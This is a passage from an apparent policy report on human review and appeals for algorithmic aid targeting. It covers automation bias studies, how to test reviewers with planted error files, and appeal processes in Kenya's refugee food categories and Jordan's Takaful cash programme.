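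Staff also need a way to check that people are choosing freely. They can offer phone scoring first at a random half of the registration desks and the ten questions first at the rest. If agreement to phone scoring falls from 95% to 60% when the questions come first, many people are accepting whatever the clerk offers first. A low refusal rate at both kinds of desk would be more reassuring, provided people can also explain what they agreed to.

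People should be able to refuse consent without their neighbours noticing. In a village where a private meeting looks suspicious, a separate table for those who refuse would pressure people to agree. Every applicant can go to the same desk and spend about the same time there, while the clerk records the choice out of sight.

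## Giving reviewers the power, information and time to disagree

Reviewers may have to reverse decisions based on family details, phone records and fingerprints. Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, list four conditions for a review that protects people: reviewers need the authority to intervene, an understanding of the system's limits, and access to records of its inputs and outputs, and the people affected need an appeal they can use. Vinck and Pham argue that an agency should not use AI to determine who gets assistance unless it has a working appeal and staff who can reverse the result.

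The article, a short comment in The Lancet Digital Health, doesn't explain how a donor or auditor could tell whether a programme meets the conditions. It also leaves out time, and the other conditions are of little use without it. An outsider could check all five in a few days.

| Condition | What to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Follow five recent overrides through to the distribution point | The family never received anything, or the person who signed the first list had to agree |
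| Understanding | Give reviewers ten past cases and ask what the model could not have known | They can recite how the model works but not how it goes wrong |
| Access | Pick 20 files at random and ask a reviewer to open the data behind each score | Only the score is there, or the data take days to arrive |
| Appeal | Ask 20 rejected families how they would get the decision reconsidered | Most don't know, or tried and heard nothing |
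| Time | Divide the hours worked by the number of files closed | Reviewers close files faster than anyone could read them |

### What authority and time cost

In the invented camp, where the model fills every place, a reviewer who finds a wrongly excluded family can agree that the family is in need but cannot give it a place. Holding back 1,500 places would let reviewers give them to such families, but 1,500 families further down the list would wait a few weeks for places that the reviewers may not use.

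Reviewers' authority also depends on how easy it is to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If agreeing takes one click and overriding takes a page of reasons and a manager's signature, an agency should expect reviewers to override few decisions, even if its policy gives them discretion. It can instead ask for one line of reasons whether the reviewer agrees or overrides.

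Managers can discourage overrides without meaning to. If a supervisor counts files closed per day, a reviewer who phones families to check their circumstances will look slow next to one who approves everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore includes an oversight principle that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career under such a measure. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, adds that people may hold back for fear that the system will prove right. If a reviewer restores aid to a family that didn't need it, the mistake is visible and has their name on it, but nobody may ever learn about a family whose aid they should have restored.

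The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, a short guide from May 2026, recommends naming one person who is accountable for every decision that AI informs. This is sensible if that person is the manager who chose the model and set the cut-off, but if it is the reviewer, the agency can blame them for faults they had no power to fix.

Time is the easiest condition to check. An official who signs 30,000 names in a four-hour afternoon spends less than half a second on each. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing the 20,000 excluded households would take about 6,700 hours, or 19 weeks for ten people working 35 hours a week. Few emergency programmes can spare that much staff time, so most have to choose which files to review properly.

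### The case against relying on reviewers

Even if an agency meets every condition in the table, its reviewers may still miss most of the model's mistakes. The best-known argument for this is in Green (2021), *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress the discretion of staff, and seven require oversight to be "meaningful".

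None of the seven defines the word, but Green finds three ideas in them: reviewers can override the algorithm, they understand how it works, and they weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its output. These are similar to Vinck and Pham's conditions. Green objects that research gives little reason to expect any of the three to improve decisions.

People who can override algorithms often do it badly. American judges regularly overrode risk scores to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release. Explaining the recommendations hasn't helped much, and in some experiments explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias (undue trust in a machine's output) but does not remove it. London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system believed they were correct three times as often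 as they were.

Green thinks the job is difficult partly because a government adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions. He thinks requiring human oversight also does harm, because it makes a poor algorithm look safe and shifts the blame from those who bought it to those who operate it. He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval for that justification before using the algorithm.

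Most of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory tasks, so it may not fully carry over to aid. Targeting models are also weaker than his argument assumes, as the Togo programme showed. But people are not obviously better at the same task. In Bangladesh, even neighbours did worse than phone data. A reviewer in an office, who knows less than the neighbours, is unlikely to estimate a family's consumption more accurately than the model from the same list of traits.

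Reviewers are more likely to be right about facts, such as who really owns a motorcycle, than about how poor a family is, which they would mostly be guessing. It is therefore more useful for a programme to ask them "Is anything here wrong or missing?" than "How poor is this family?"

### When the wrong scores reached real staff

The best evidence that staff can catch wrong data comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers at the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from administrative records. When the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the system marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

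Some of the model's inputs then came through wrongly, often as zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low, though most were only slightly off. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used it in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to examine what workers did with wrong scores. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those in which workers had no choice. For each report, they could recalculate the score the model should have given.

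Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the system had marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They therefore rejected mistaken flags somewhat more often than flags overall (43% compared with 34%), so they had some ability to tell which flags were wrong.

Call workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers who followed up the investigated cases opened a file for more than half of those with scores that were too low and for 15% of the others, which suggests that the call workers had picked up real risks.

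This is encouraging for aid, because a child whose score was too low resembles a family in need whom a targeting model has ranked as comfortable. But the call workers had advantages that few aid reviewers have. They heard the call, could open the original records, which were still correct, and had done the job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not separate the effects of these advantages, and they ask whether staff hired after the tool's arrival would do as well. A "wrong" score here also means one that differed from what the model would have calculated with the right data, so the study doesn't show that workers could spot a bad prediction made from good data.

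The workers corrected individual cases but apparently did not realise that the system itself had a fault. They saw only the score, not the inputs, so each odd result may have looked like a one-off. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy advises agencies to record every override. If somebody reads those records each week, 40 overrides that all mention a household size of zero will reveal a fault that no single reviewer could see.

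### How strong automation bias is

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment that the EDPS briefing also cites, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced readers rated 20% correctly. The most experienced rated 46% correctly, although they read this kind of image every working day.

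*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used specialists doing something close to their own job. When specialists on realistic tasks did show the bias, it tended to be much weaker. Thirteen studies are too few to be conclusive, and the mammogram experiment conflicts with this pattern, but they give an agency a reason to choose reviewers who know the work and care about the result.

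Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants made a decision about a teacher after seeing a prediction of the teacher's performance that other evidence in the file contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, including in the third experiment, where the participants were civil servants. This rules out a special deference to machines in that setting, but participants may still have deferred too much to both sources and given the contrary evidence too little weight.

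### Following the model for some people and not for others

Automation bias makes reviewers miss errors regardless of who the applicant is. Reviewers may also override the model readily for families they sympathise with and accept its output for everyone else. The final list could then favour one ethnic group over another even if the model treated both identically.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In their second experiment, participants followed a negative prediction more often when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. That experiment took place shortly after a Dutch scandal in which the tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a risk-scoring algorithm.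 The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but nobody had tested the officials before the scandal.

A reviewer's professional hunches may have a similar effect. In a survey experiment, 124 Dutch police officers trusted an algorithm's advice more when it matched what they already thought, though they did not follow it blindly. A reviewer like this will catch only the errors that surprise them. If they expect people from a certain district to lie about their income, a score that wrongly excludes a family from that district will look right.

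Two newer experiments show how hard it is for people to filter out a model's bias. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports on one by the European Commission's researchers, in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got a system designed to be fair, and others got a discriminatory one. Participants followed the advice in about 55% of cases with both systems. The fair system reduced discrimination by gender but not by nationality, because participants still acted on their own preferences.

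In a University of Washington experiment, described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 528 participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants chose once without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased and severely biased. Wilson and colleagues, who ran the experiment, report that participants chose evenly between racial groups when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

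An agency therefore has to check both whether the model is fair before any reviewer sees its output and whether reviewers' overrides help some groups more than others. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool made racial differences worse. Green cites American courts where judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The agency can't know which case it resembles until it compares its own overrides by group.

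None of these experiments tested aid workers. The closest evidence from the sector comes from the International Rescue Committee, whose early AI pilots drafted answers for people seeking information. The drafts met its quality standards about 75% of the time, so staff had to check them before sending. The organisation doesn't report how many of the bad drafts its staff caught, and checking a written answer is easier than checking a poverty score. Aid reviewers might do better than the people in these experiments because they know the district, or worse because they are exhausted and have 300 files left. Some also live among the applicants and have relatives, friends and enemies on the list. An agency can only find out how well its reviewers catch errors by testing them.

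### What belongs in the reviewer's file

The Allegheny workers could correct a wrong score because they had something to compare it with. An aid reviewer needs the same, in a file short enough to read in the time available. For an excluded household in the camp, assessed by a proxy means test, it might look like this:

| Part of the file | Example |
|---|---|
| Data used | Four people, metal roof, one motorcycle, no livestock; the mother answered the questions |
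| Dates | Interview 14 months ago; formula built from a survey three years ago |
| Score and uncertainty | Just on the wrong side of the cut-off; of 100 surveyed households with similar scores, 41 were in need |
| What the model cannot see | Illness, debt, anyone who has joined or left since the interview |
| The household's own account | Husband left in March and took the motorcycle; two nieces now live with them; mother can't carry water since an operation |

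The last row shows that at least two of the facts behind the score are out of date. A reviewer given only the score would have seen a household that narrowly failed to qualify.

The dates need to cover the model as well as the household's information. A correct answer from last week can still be scored by a formula whose weights reflect prices and jobs from before a war. For phone data, the file should give the months covered and the number of days the phone was active, since 11 days of use in six months probably means the family mostly used another SIM card. For decisions about which areas receive aid, it should give the date of the satellite images and list any flood, fighting or large movement of people since then.

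The EDPS briefing recommends giving operators confidence scores, but these help only if operators know what the scores refer to. "Confidence: 87%" could refer to the model's estimate of the family's consumption, to its prediction that consumption is above the cut-off, or to something else. A count of similar households is harder to misread. The agency can take the households in its evaluation survey whose scores fall in the same narrow band as the family's and count how many were in need. If the band contains only 12 households, the file should show that too.

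Each kind of model misses different things, so the list of blind spots in the file has to match the model in use. A proxy means test records a motorcycle but not who rides it. A phone-based model has no data on a person who borrows their sister's phone. A satellite image doesn't show that three families share one large house. A reviewer who gets only a general warning that "the model may contain errors" won't know what to look for.

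Reviewers should have the household's own words or a recording, with a translation by someone who speaks the household's language, and not just a language model's summary. Vinck and Pham report from their own ongoing evaluation that language models do reasonably well on needs that people state directly, such as hunger or shelter, but less well on discrimination, safety and other matters that people describe indirectly because of fear or stigma. A woman who says that she "does not go to the distribution point when the guards change" may be describing a threat, which a summary could reduce to a transport problem.

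The experiments Green reviews suggest caution about showing reviewers a written explanation of the model's result, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong score more convincing. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that showing workers the model's inputs might have exposed the fault in Allegheny County sooner, or might have discouraged them from opening the original records. It is safer to show reviewers the recorded facts next to the household's account and let them compare the two.

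### Whether to judge before seeing the score

If reviewers tend to go along with the AI's score, the agency can show it to them later. The reviewer first reads the facts and the household's account and records a provisional judgement. The reviewer then sees the score, makes a final decision, and gives a reason if it differs from the provisional judgement.

Green counts this among the few measures with promising evidence. In one study he cites, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including asking for their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants liked them least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Tired staff with a long queue may start entering "excluded" as their own decision without considering the case,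 just to reach the next step.

A better objection to having reviewers record a judgement before they see the score is that they may then defend that judgement. The police officers' experience suggests that reviewers could judge the score by their first hunch. A reviewer prejudiced against a group would then record a prejudiced judgement and ignore a score that contradicted it. When the model is right and the reviewer is wrong, seeing the score first would help.

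On balance it still seems better for reviewers to judge each file before seeing the score, because the agency can then compare their provisional judgements with their final decisions. If a reviewer's provisional judgements favour a family in 200 of 1,000 files but the final decisions do so in only 20, the score is changing their mind nearly every time they favour a family. If the provisional judgements differ between ethnic groups with similar facts, the bias comes from the reviewer. An agency that shows the score first can't distinguish the score's influence from the reviewer's own bias. The first question should be narrow, such as which recorded facts are wrong or missing, so that reviewers commit to evidence before they commit to a verdict.

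Hiding the model's score achieves little if every file in the queue belongs to an excluded household, because the reviewer already knows the result. The agency can mix in files from households that the model selected. It should not remove any of those households from the list based on a reviewer's view, since a family shouldn't lose its food because of a procedure meant to keep reviewers attentive.

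### Independence from the first decision

A second reviewer adds little if they repeat the first one's work. Clearly, nobody should review their own decision. This excludes the official who signed the list, the community leader who nominated recipients, and the contractor who built the model and would have to admit that it failed.

A junior officer reviewing their own manager's decision has a strong reason to find it correct, so reviewers should report to someone who did not approve the list and whose performance isn't judged by how few changes it needs. This may be impossible in a field office with three staff. Two offices can then exchange files, although reviewers in another district will know less about the local area.

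Reviewers who work independently can still rely on the same evidence. If two reviewers each catch 30% of errors and their chances of missing an error are unrelated, together they catch 51%, because the second finds 30% of the 70% that the first missed. But if both read only the same wrong record, they will miss the same families, and the second reviewer will add almost nothing. The second reviewer's time is usually better spent on a phone call to the household, a visit, or a conversation with a neighbour whom the family suggests. The second reviewer should also form a view before reading the first one's reasons, as with the score.

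### Testing for rubber-stamping

*VITAL (2026)*, a framework for testing AI in drug development, treats human review as a control that can fail and therefore needs testing. An aid agency can test its reviewers by putting files with known errors into their normal queue and counting how many they catch. Allegheny County ran such a test by accident, and an agency that runs one deliberately can avoid the harm.

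For the test, the agency needs 50 files in which the model's result is wrong and someone has established why. The best source is past cases in which a field visit showed that a family was wrongly excluded. Staff can restore the file to its state before the visit and change the name and number. The agency can also take the file of a correctly selected household and introduce an error, such as another family's livestock or a household size of two instead of seven. Each file has to contain a clue that a careful reader could find, such as an account that mentions five children, because otherwise reviewers could only catch the error by luck.

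One person outside the review team keeps the list of planted test files and stops any decision on them from reaching the payment system. If reviewers normally phone applicants, a colleague has to answer those calls in the family's place. The planted files are added gradually, making up perhaps one in 20 of the files reviewed over a month. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when. They should also know that the agency will not punish individuals over the results, because people who fear for their jobs will override everything that looks odd until the month is over.

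Suppose the reviewers catch 15 of the 50. The detection rate is 15/50, or 30%. Chance alone could have made it higher or lower, and the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.127,

or about 13 percentage points. The true rate is probably somewhere between 17% and 43%. This is imprecise, but it is enough to reject a claim that reviewers catch most mistakes. If they catch none, the true rate is probably below about 6%, and the agency has rubber-stamping in all but name. The margin assumes that each file is a separate trial. If one tired person handled half of them, the uncertainty is larger. With five reviewers and ten files each, the test can assess the team but not rank its members.

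At a 30% detection rate, reviewers would find about 1,800 of the 6,000 families in the camp left out by mistake, even if they read the files of all 20,000 excluded households. The other 4,200 would remain excluded, and their records would show that a person had examined their case.

Counting overrides is a poor substitute for all this. A reviewer who never overrides a decision is hard to defend, but a reasonable-looking override rate proves very little. Suppose two reviewers each read 1,000 files from the excluded households, 300 of which belong to families in need.

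| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Families in need restored | 30 | 90 |
| Families not in need added | 70 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 10% | 30% |

Reviewer A could have got this result by choosing families at random. Reviewer B has the same override rate but restores three times as many of the right families. A low override rate can also be a good sign. If a model made only ten mistakes in 1,000 files, a perfect reviewer would override 1% of its results.

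For the same reason, the test needs a second set of 50 files in which the model was right. If the reviewers override 15 of those too, they caught the 15 errors in the first set only because they override three files in ten, whether the model is right or wrong. If they override only two, they can tell good results from bad ones. Any report to a donor should include both numbers.

The planted files can also show whether reviewers override selectively. The agency makes two versions of each file that differ only in something irrelevant to need, such as a surname that signals ethnicity, and sends them to different reviewers. Fifty files are too few. The agency needs about 90 per group to have a good chance of distinguishing a 30% detection rate for one group from a 50% rate for another, so a small programme may have to collect results over several rounds.

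None of the laws that require human review sets a pass mark for such a test, so the agency should choose one before it sees the results. The missed files will often suggest a remedy. If reviewers caught wrong family sizes but no outdated interviews, the interview date may be on the second page of the file, where it is easy to miss. If they caught errors in the morning and missed them after four o'clock, they have too many files. The agency can make the change and plant another 50 files with errors. If the rate still doesn't rise, Green's conclusion applies to that programme. Its reviewers are not making up for the model's mistakes, so the agency has to improve the model or stop using it for those decisions.

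## Running an appeal that can change the outcome

A family that appeals can give a reviewer information the model didn't have, for example that they sold their motorcycle or lost a job in May. For this to matter, the agency has to send a notice with reasons, offer several ways to reply, allow enough time and keep providing food in the meantime. It then has to give the case to someone new, answer in writing, and tell the family where else to go if the answer is wrong. Refugee food aid in Kenya and a cash programme in Jordan have both had to deal with thousands of appeals, and each shows where this process fails.

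### Kenya's four categories

Refugees in Kenya's camps had already lost much of their aid before they were sorted into categories. Rations were at 60% of the minimum food basket in January 2025 and had nearly halved by June, when WFP also stopped its cash transfers. Innovations for Poverty Action (2026) treats these cuts as the first of two shocks that year. The second was the August switch from equal rations to four categories, a system known as "differentiated assistance". The switch covered Kakuma, the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement and the Dadaab camps near Somalia.

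The household shares below are for Kakuma and come from Development and Cooperation's *Ending up in the last category means no food at all*. Rations are percentages of the minimum food basket.

| Category | Who belongs in it | Share of households | Ration, August 2025 | Ration, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly vulnerable, such as households headed by a child or a disabled person | 29% | 40% | 60% |
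| 2 | Limited ability to meet basic needs | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | Partially self-reliant, with some work or other livelihood | 16% | None | 20% |
| 4 | Self-reliant, such as traders and business owners | 4% | None | None |

The other 11% of households had no category. In August, WFP gave food only to Categories 1 and 2, so households still waiting for a category got nothing, even though nobody had found them self-reliant.

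According to WFP's *Kenya Country Brief, June 2025* (2025), the data came from a government drive to register refugees in the Enhanced Single Registry, Kenya's social protection database, and WFP and UNHCR then used the records to refine the categories. The June brief gives 102,177 households and 510,885 people. That is exactly five people per household, so the number of people is probably an estimate. WFP's *Kenya Country Brief, May 2025* (2025) gives 138,056 households. WFP describes the scheme as sorting households by socio-economic status and capacity, but does not call it AI. The June brief does not include the rule used to assign a family to a category based on its answers.

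Refugees had protested over food and water shortages as early as March 2025, the Kenyan newspaper Nation reported, so the categories were not the only cause of the later unrest. On 28 July, demonstrations in Kalobeyei turned violent, according to WFP's *Kenya Country Brief, August 2025* (2025). Police killed at least two people during protests against the new system, Bakewell and colleagues wrote on allAfrica. WFP blamed the unrest on misinformation, political interference and uncertainty about the ration cuts, and had to suspend distributions temporarily.

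### How Jordan's Takaful ranks families

Jordan's National Aid Fund, a government agency, launched the Takaful cash programme in 2019 with the help of World Bank loans. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) explains how the Fund chooses recipients. The Fund first removes households that fail basic conditions, such as being headed by a Jordanian citizen and living below the official poverty line. A formula then estimates the income and wealth of the rest from 57 weighted indicators, including family size, illness, housing, livestock, cars, and water and electricity use. The Fund ranks the households and gives places to the poorest until none are left.

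In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, each paying 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month. The formula is modelled on a proxy means test, and Human Rights Watch could not determine whether it uses AI.

Much of the data comes from 37 government agencies. Applicants supply the rest, and some errors begin there. Several people said the online form rejected them if their living expenses exceeded their income. The Fund said it allowed a gap of about 20%. Ten applicants got past the limit by overstating their income or understating their expenses. Overstating income could get them rejected for aid, because the formula uses the declared income whenever it is higher than the formula's estimate. To correct the figure on appeal, they would have to contradict their own form.

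The World Bank replied that Takaful was among Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes. The Fund said that no single indicator excludes a family, except a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars, and that about a quarter of recipients own cars. It refused to publish the full list of indicators and weights, which it said were for internal use and constantly changing. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace the ranking with benefits for whole groups, such as all children or all older people. Its 70 interviews document ways the formula can go wrong but don't measure how often it does.

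In 2021 the Fund stopped using the ranking to set the size of payments, after people complained that the amounts were arbitrary and confusing. In 2023 the World Bank was helping to refine the formula and expected to disclose an evaluation that July. Later that year Jordan adopted a data protection law with a right to correct personal data. That right should help people whose records are wrong, but it won't let them find out how much a record affected the decision.

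### A notice with reasons people can use

Takaful tells rejected applicants, by text message or online, that they are "not among the poorest". They can't dispute this because Takaful gives them only the result. Five people told Human Rights Watch they thought a car had counted against them, but they were guessing.

In Kakuma, Dominic Longolol's family ended up in Category 4 even though he had lost his job as an interpreter for the Kenya Red Cross. "No one explained the criteria," he told Development and Cooperation. If his old job was the reason, a notice that mentioned it would have let him simply reply that he had lost it.

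WFP explained the scheme in general terms through town halls, radio, posters and helpdesks, and across all its Kenyan programmes it sent 103 text-message campaigns to about 840,000 people. Yet only half the people it surveyed felt adequately informed, partly because of language barriers and low literacy. People can learn from a radio announcement what Category 4 means, but not why their own family is in it.

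Refugees in Kakuma already get individual decisions about their legal status. According to UNHCR, Kenyan officials issue decision letters every Friday, and they phone and text each person with the date to collect theirs. Anyone they refuse has 30 days to appeal to a separate Refugee Appeals Board. Sending every household a letter about its food category would have taken more work, because status decisions come in small batches and the food categories covered more than 100,000 households at once. But a text message or a printed slip at the last distribution would have been enough.

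For a household in the invented camp, which uses a proxy means test, the notice could read:

> We have not selected your household for food. Our records from March show four people, a metal roof and a motorcycle. Without the motorcycle, we would have selected you. If any of this is wrong or has changed, you have until 30 June to ask us for a new decision. You can come to any helpdesk, call this free number or send someone you trust. You do not need documents. Someone who had no part in the first decision will look at your case and write to you by 31 July. Until then you will keep your present ration.

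A computer can find the fact that decided the outcome by changing each recorded fact in turn and recalculating the score. If no single change would qualify the household for aid, the notice can give the two facts with the largest effect. If the model uses phone records, the household has no such fact to correct, so the notice should offer a new decision based on the ten-question scorecard.

People may cheat once they know what counts, as agencies often object, but secrecy does not stop them. In the Jordanian village of Burbaita, a community activist told Human Rights Watch that he had six or seven of his neighbours' cars registered in his name, because people had worked out that cars were a problem. Secrecy mostly hurts families who guess wrong, or who would never think of hiding a car. An agency can tell each household which facts mattered in its case without publishing every weight, and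 then check the claims made on appeal. Neighbours who compare notices will still learn something about the formula, but that seems acceptable.

### Filing an appeal, and by when

Offering several channels achieves little if people don't know about them. Takaful's applicants can seek help online, by phone or at any of 68 branches, but in a 2020 survey by the Fund and UNICEF, 75% of respondents did not know they had a right to give feedback or complain about registration, and 67% had not heard of the helpline. One man, Misha'al, spent half a day trying to find out why his payments had stopped. His local office sent him to another one, about 90 minutes from his home, where he found dozens of people ahead of him and gave up.

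The Kenyan camps did better on this point. WFP ran eight helpdesks, a free hotline, an email address and a text service, and 79% of the people it surveyed knew how to reach it. But people with disabilities submitted fewer than 1% of the cases in its feedback system, even though disability is one of the criteria for Category 1. Some may not have known they were in the wrong category, or may have been unable to reach a helpdesk.

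A helpdesk clerk can write the appeal down as the person speaks, read it back and hand over a slip with a date and number. The family can then prove they appealed if another clerk later can't find the case. The agency should also accept appeals from relatives, neighbours and local organisations. Nobody should have to pay to appeal. In Jordan, copy shops and phone shops charge to fill in people's applications, and a similar trade could easily develop around appeals.

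The 30 days allowed for refugee-status appeals would also be reasonable for aid. A much shorter period would shut out people who were ill or away, while an agency with no deadline wouldn't know how many places to keep for successful appeals. But the deadline should apply only to appeals about mistakes in the original assessment. A family whose circumstances have changed should be able to request a new assessment at any time.

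The Kenyan cuts changed people's circumstances after the government had collected its registry data in April 2025. WFP stopped the cash transfers in June. One shopkeeper in Kakuma told Bakewell and colleagues that about 90% of his sales had been paid for with those transfers, and that he had since closed his shop. A registry entry that correctly recorded a business in April could therefore be wrong by August. Conditions keep changing. About 351,000 refugees in Kenya faced crisis-level hunger or worse in September 2026, according to Capital FM's *2.7mn Kenyans Face Crisis-Level Food Insecurity in ASALs, IPC Report Finds* (2026), and analysts expected flooding to raise the number to 430,000 by January.

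Some appeals challenge a rule that the agency applied as intended. A Jordanian woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Fatima has four children, but her husband was Egyptian and Jordanian law does not let her pass on her citizenship. Takaful's formula counts only Jordanian members, so it treats her as a household of one. Correcting her record cannot help. A reviewer should log cases like hers separately and send them every month to whoever can change the rule. Rule changes also help people who never complained, as when WFP gave all households in Category 3 a $4 cash transfer later in 2025.

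### Food while the appeal is open

In February 2026, about 39,000 people in Dadaab lost their food and cash aid because the authorities believed they were Kenyan citizens, Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports, citing the Kenyan government's refugee department. The aid stopped without warning. A year earlier, an assessment had found that Abdullahi Yasin Warsame's family of 13 depended entirely on food aid. Then his name appeared on a list of alleged citizens, though he says he is not one. He has gone back to the offices repeatedly, and says staff told him only that his ration card was no longer in the system.

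Al-Araby Al-Jadeed does not explain how officials compiled the list, and nothing in its report suggests that they used AI. They may have compared refugee records with the national identity register. A correct match could still lead to a bad decision, as with the Kenyans who were refused identity cards. Abshiro Adam Ibrahim obtained a Kenyan identity card in 2025, after 32 years in the camps. Her household of eight then stopped receiving 100 kg of rice, 16 litres of oil and $30 every two months. The government can fairly argue that refugee aid is not meant for citizens, but her card doesn't establish the status of the other seven or show that any of them can buy food.

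Warsame would find it hard to prove that he is not Kenyan. The agency could much more easily show him the record it relied on, so that he could say if it belonged to someone else. It should do this before it stops the food. Camp leaders in Dadaab went to the offices many times without getting a response that changed anything.

Even a successful appeal can come too late. WFP handed out food for June and July 2025 together, then food for August and September together. It planned an extra distribution in September for households whose appeals had moved them to a higher category. A family wrongly placed in Category 3 had no ration from the end of July until that extra distribution.

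Continuing aid during an appeal may encourage people to appeal just to keep receiving it. If all 20,000 excluded households in the invented camp appealed to get another month of food, reviewers working at 45 minutes a case would need 15,000 hours. The agency can avoid this by hearing appeals before it changes anyone's ration. If everyone has been getting an equal share, the agency can send the notices and keep the shares equal for another month or so. This costs no extra money, because the same food goes to the same people, but the families in greatest need wait longer for a full ration. An agency that has already cut some families off can't use this method, but it should at least restore the ration of anyone whose appeal it fails to decide on time.

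### A new decision and a written answer

WFP, UNHCR and Kenya's Department of Refugee Services designed the four categories with other partners. The three also ran the Joint Recourse Mechanism, which heard complaints about the categories. WFP and UNHCR trained 102 staff from the department and partner organisations for the work. An advantage of this joint control is that these organisations can move a family to another category. But WFP does not say, in describing the mechanism, whether the people who heard complaints had also taken part in the original sorting.

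The new decision-maker also needs new evidence. *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues, 2021) describes a formula that has been used to allocate cash to Syrian refugees in Lebanon. It predicts a household's spending from facts that aid agencies already have on file. In a blind test on a fresh sample, it compared well with a proxy means test that would have required a survey of every household. The formula is cheap to run because it needs no such survey, but if a family's recorded facts are correct, running it again will produce the same score. An appeal can then succeed only if the new decision-maker considers facts outside the formula. There seems to be no public figure for how many appeals in Lebanon have succeeded.

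A home visit can supply such facts if the visitor checks the point in dispute. If the dispute is about a car, the visitor should ask who owns it and whether it runs. Jordan's National Aid Fund uses visits, in person or by video, to correct records and re-rank families. Three families told Human Rights Watch that interviewers wanted stereotypical evidence of poverty. One interviewer asked a couple to point their camera at "something messy". Looking for this kind of evidence favours families who know how to look poor.

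Fatima appealed online. The Fund confirmed its decision without explaining it, so she still doesn't know whether her husband's nationality was the reason. A useful answer is short: "You told us that your shop has closed. Our colleague visited on 8 July and found it empty. You will receive food from 3 August." A refusal needs the same detail so the family can decide whether to provide more evidence or take the case further. A clerk can read the answer aloud in private to people who can't read.

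Agencies tend to publish how many complaints they answered. The Fund claims a response rate of 98%, and WFP closed 99% of the 19,654 cases its general feedback system in Kenya handled in 2025. A case counts as closed whether the agency restored the family's food aid or refused to.

### What happened to Kenya's 12,000 complaints

After the categorisation, the Joint Recourse Mechanism received more than 12,000 complaints. If each came from a different household, about one household in ten complained. WFP planned an extra distribution for September, which suggests that some families had moved to a higher category within weeks.

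WFP's description of the mechanism gives no number for these families, and the number can't be worked out from its later totals. WFP's *Kenya Country Brief, December 2025* (2025) reports that the agency reached 604,036 refugees that month, up from 512,887 in August. But WFP began feeding Category 3 between those months, so the increase doesn't measure successful appeals.

Joljol Yahya, a master's student who has lived in Kakuma as a refugee for more than ten years, gives a different account on the blog of the Refugee Law Initiative, a research centre in London. He writes that refugees have no structured, accessible or timely way to challenge a wrong category. He says the categorisation has affected him too and that he finds it hard to file a complaint because he has no job or income.

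His post contradicts itself, since he also writes that proper and timely channels exist. WFP's figures show that a channel existed and that thousands of people used it, but not that it worked for most of them. A refugee who called the free hotline, got a case number and never heard whether anyone had looked at his category might reasonably say he had no appeal. WFP could largely settle the disagreement by publishing how many complaints reviewers upheld, how long families waited, and how the results differed between the camps.

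### A further step outside the agency

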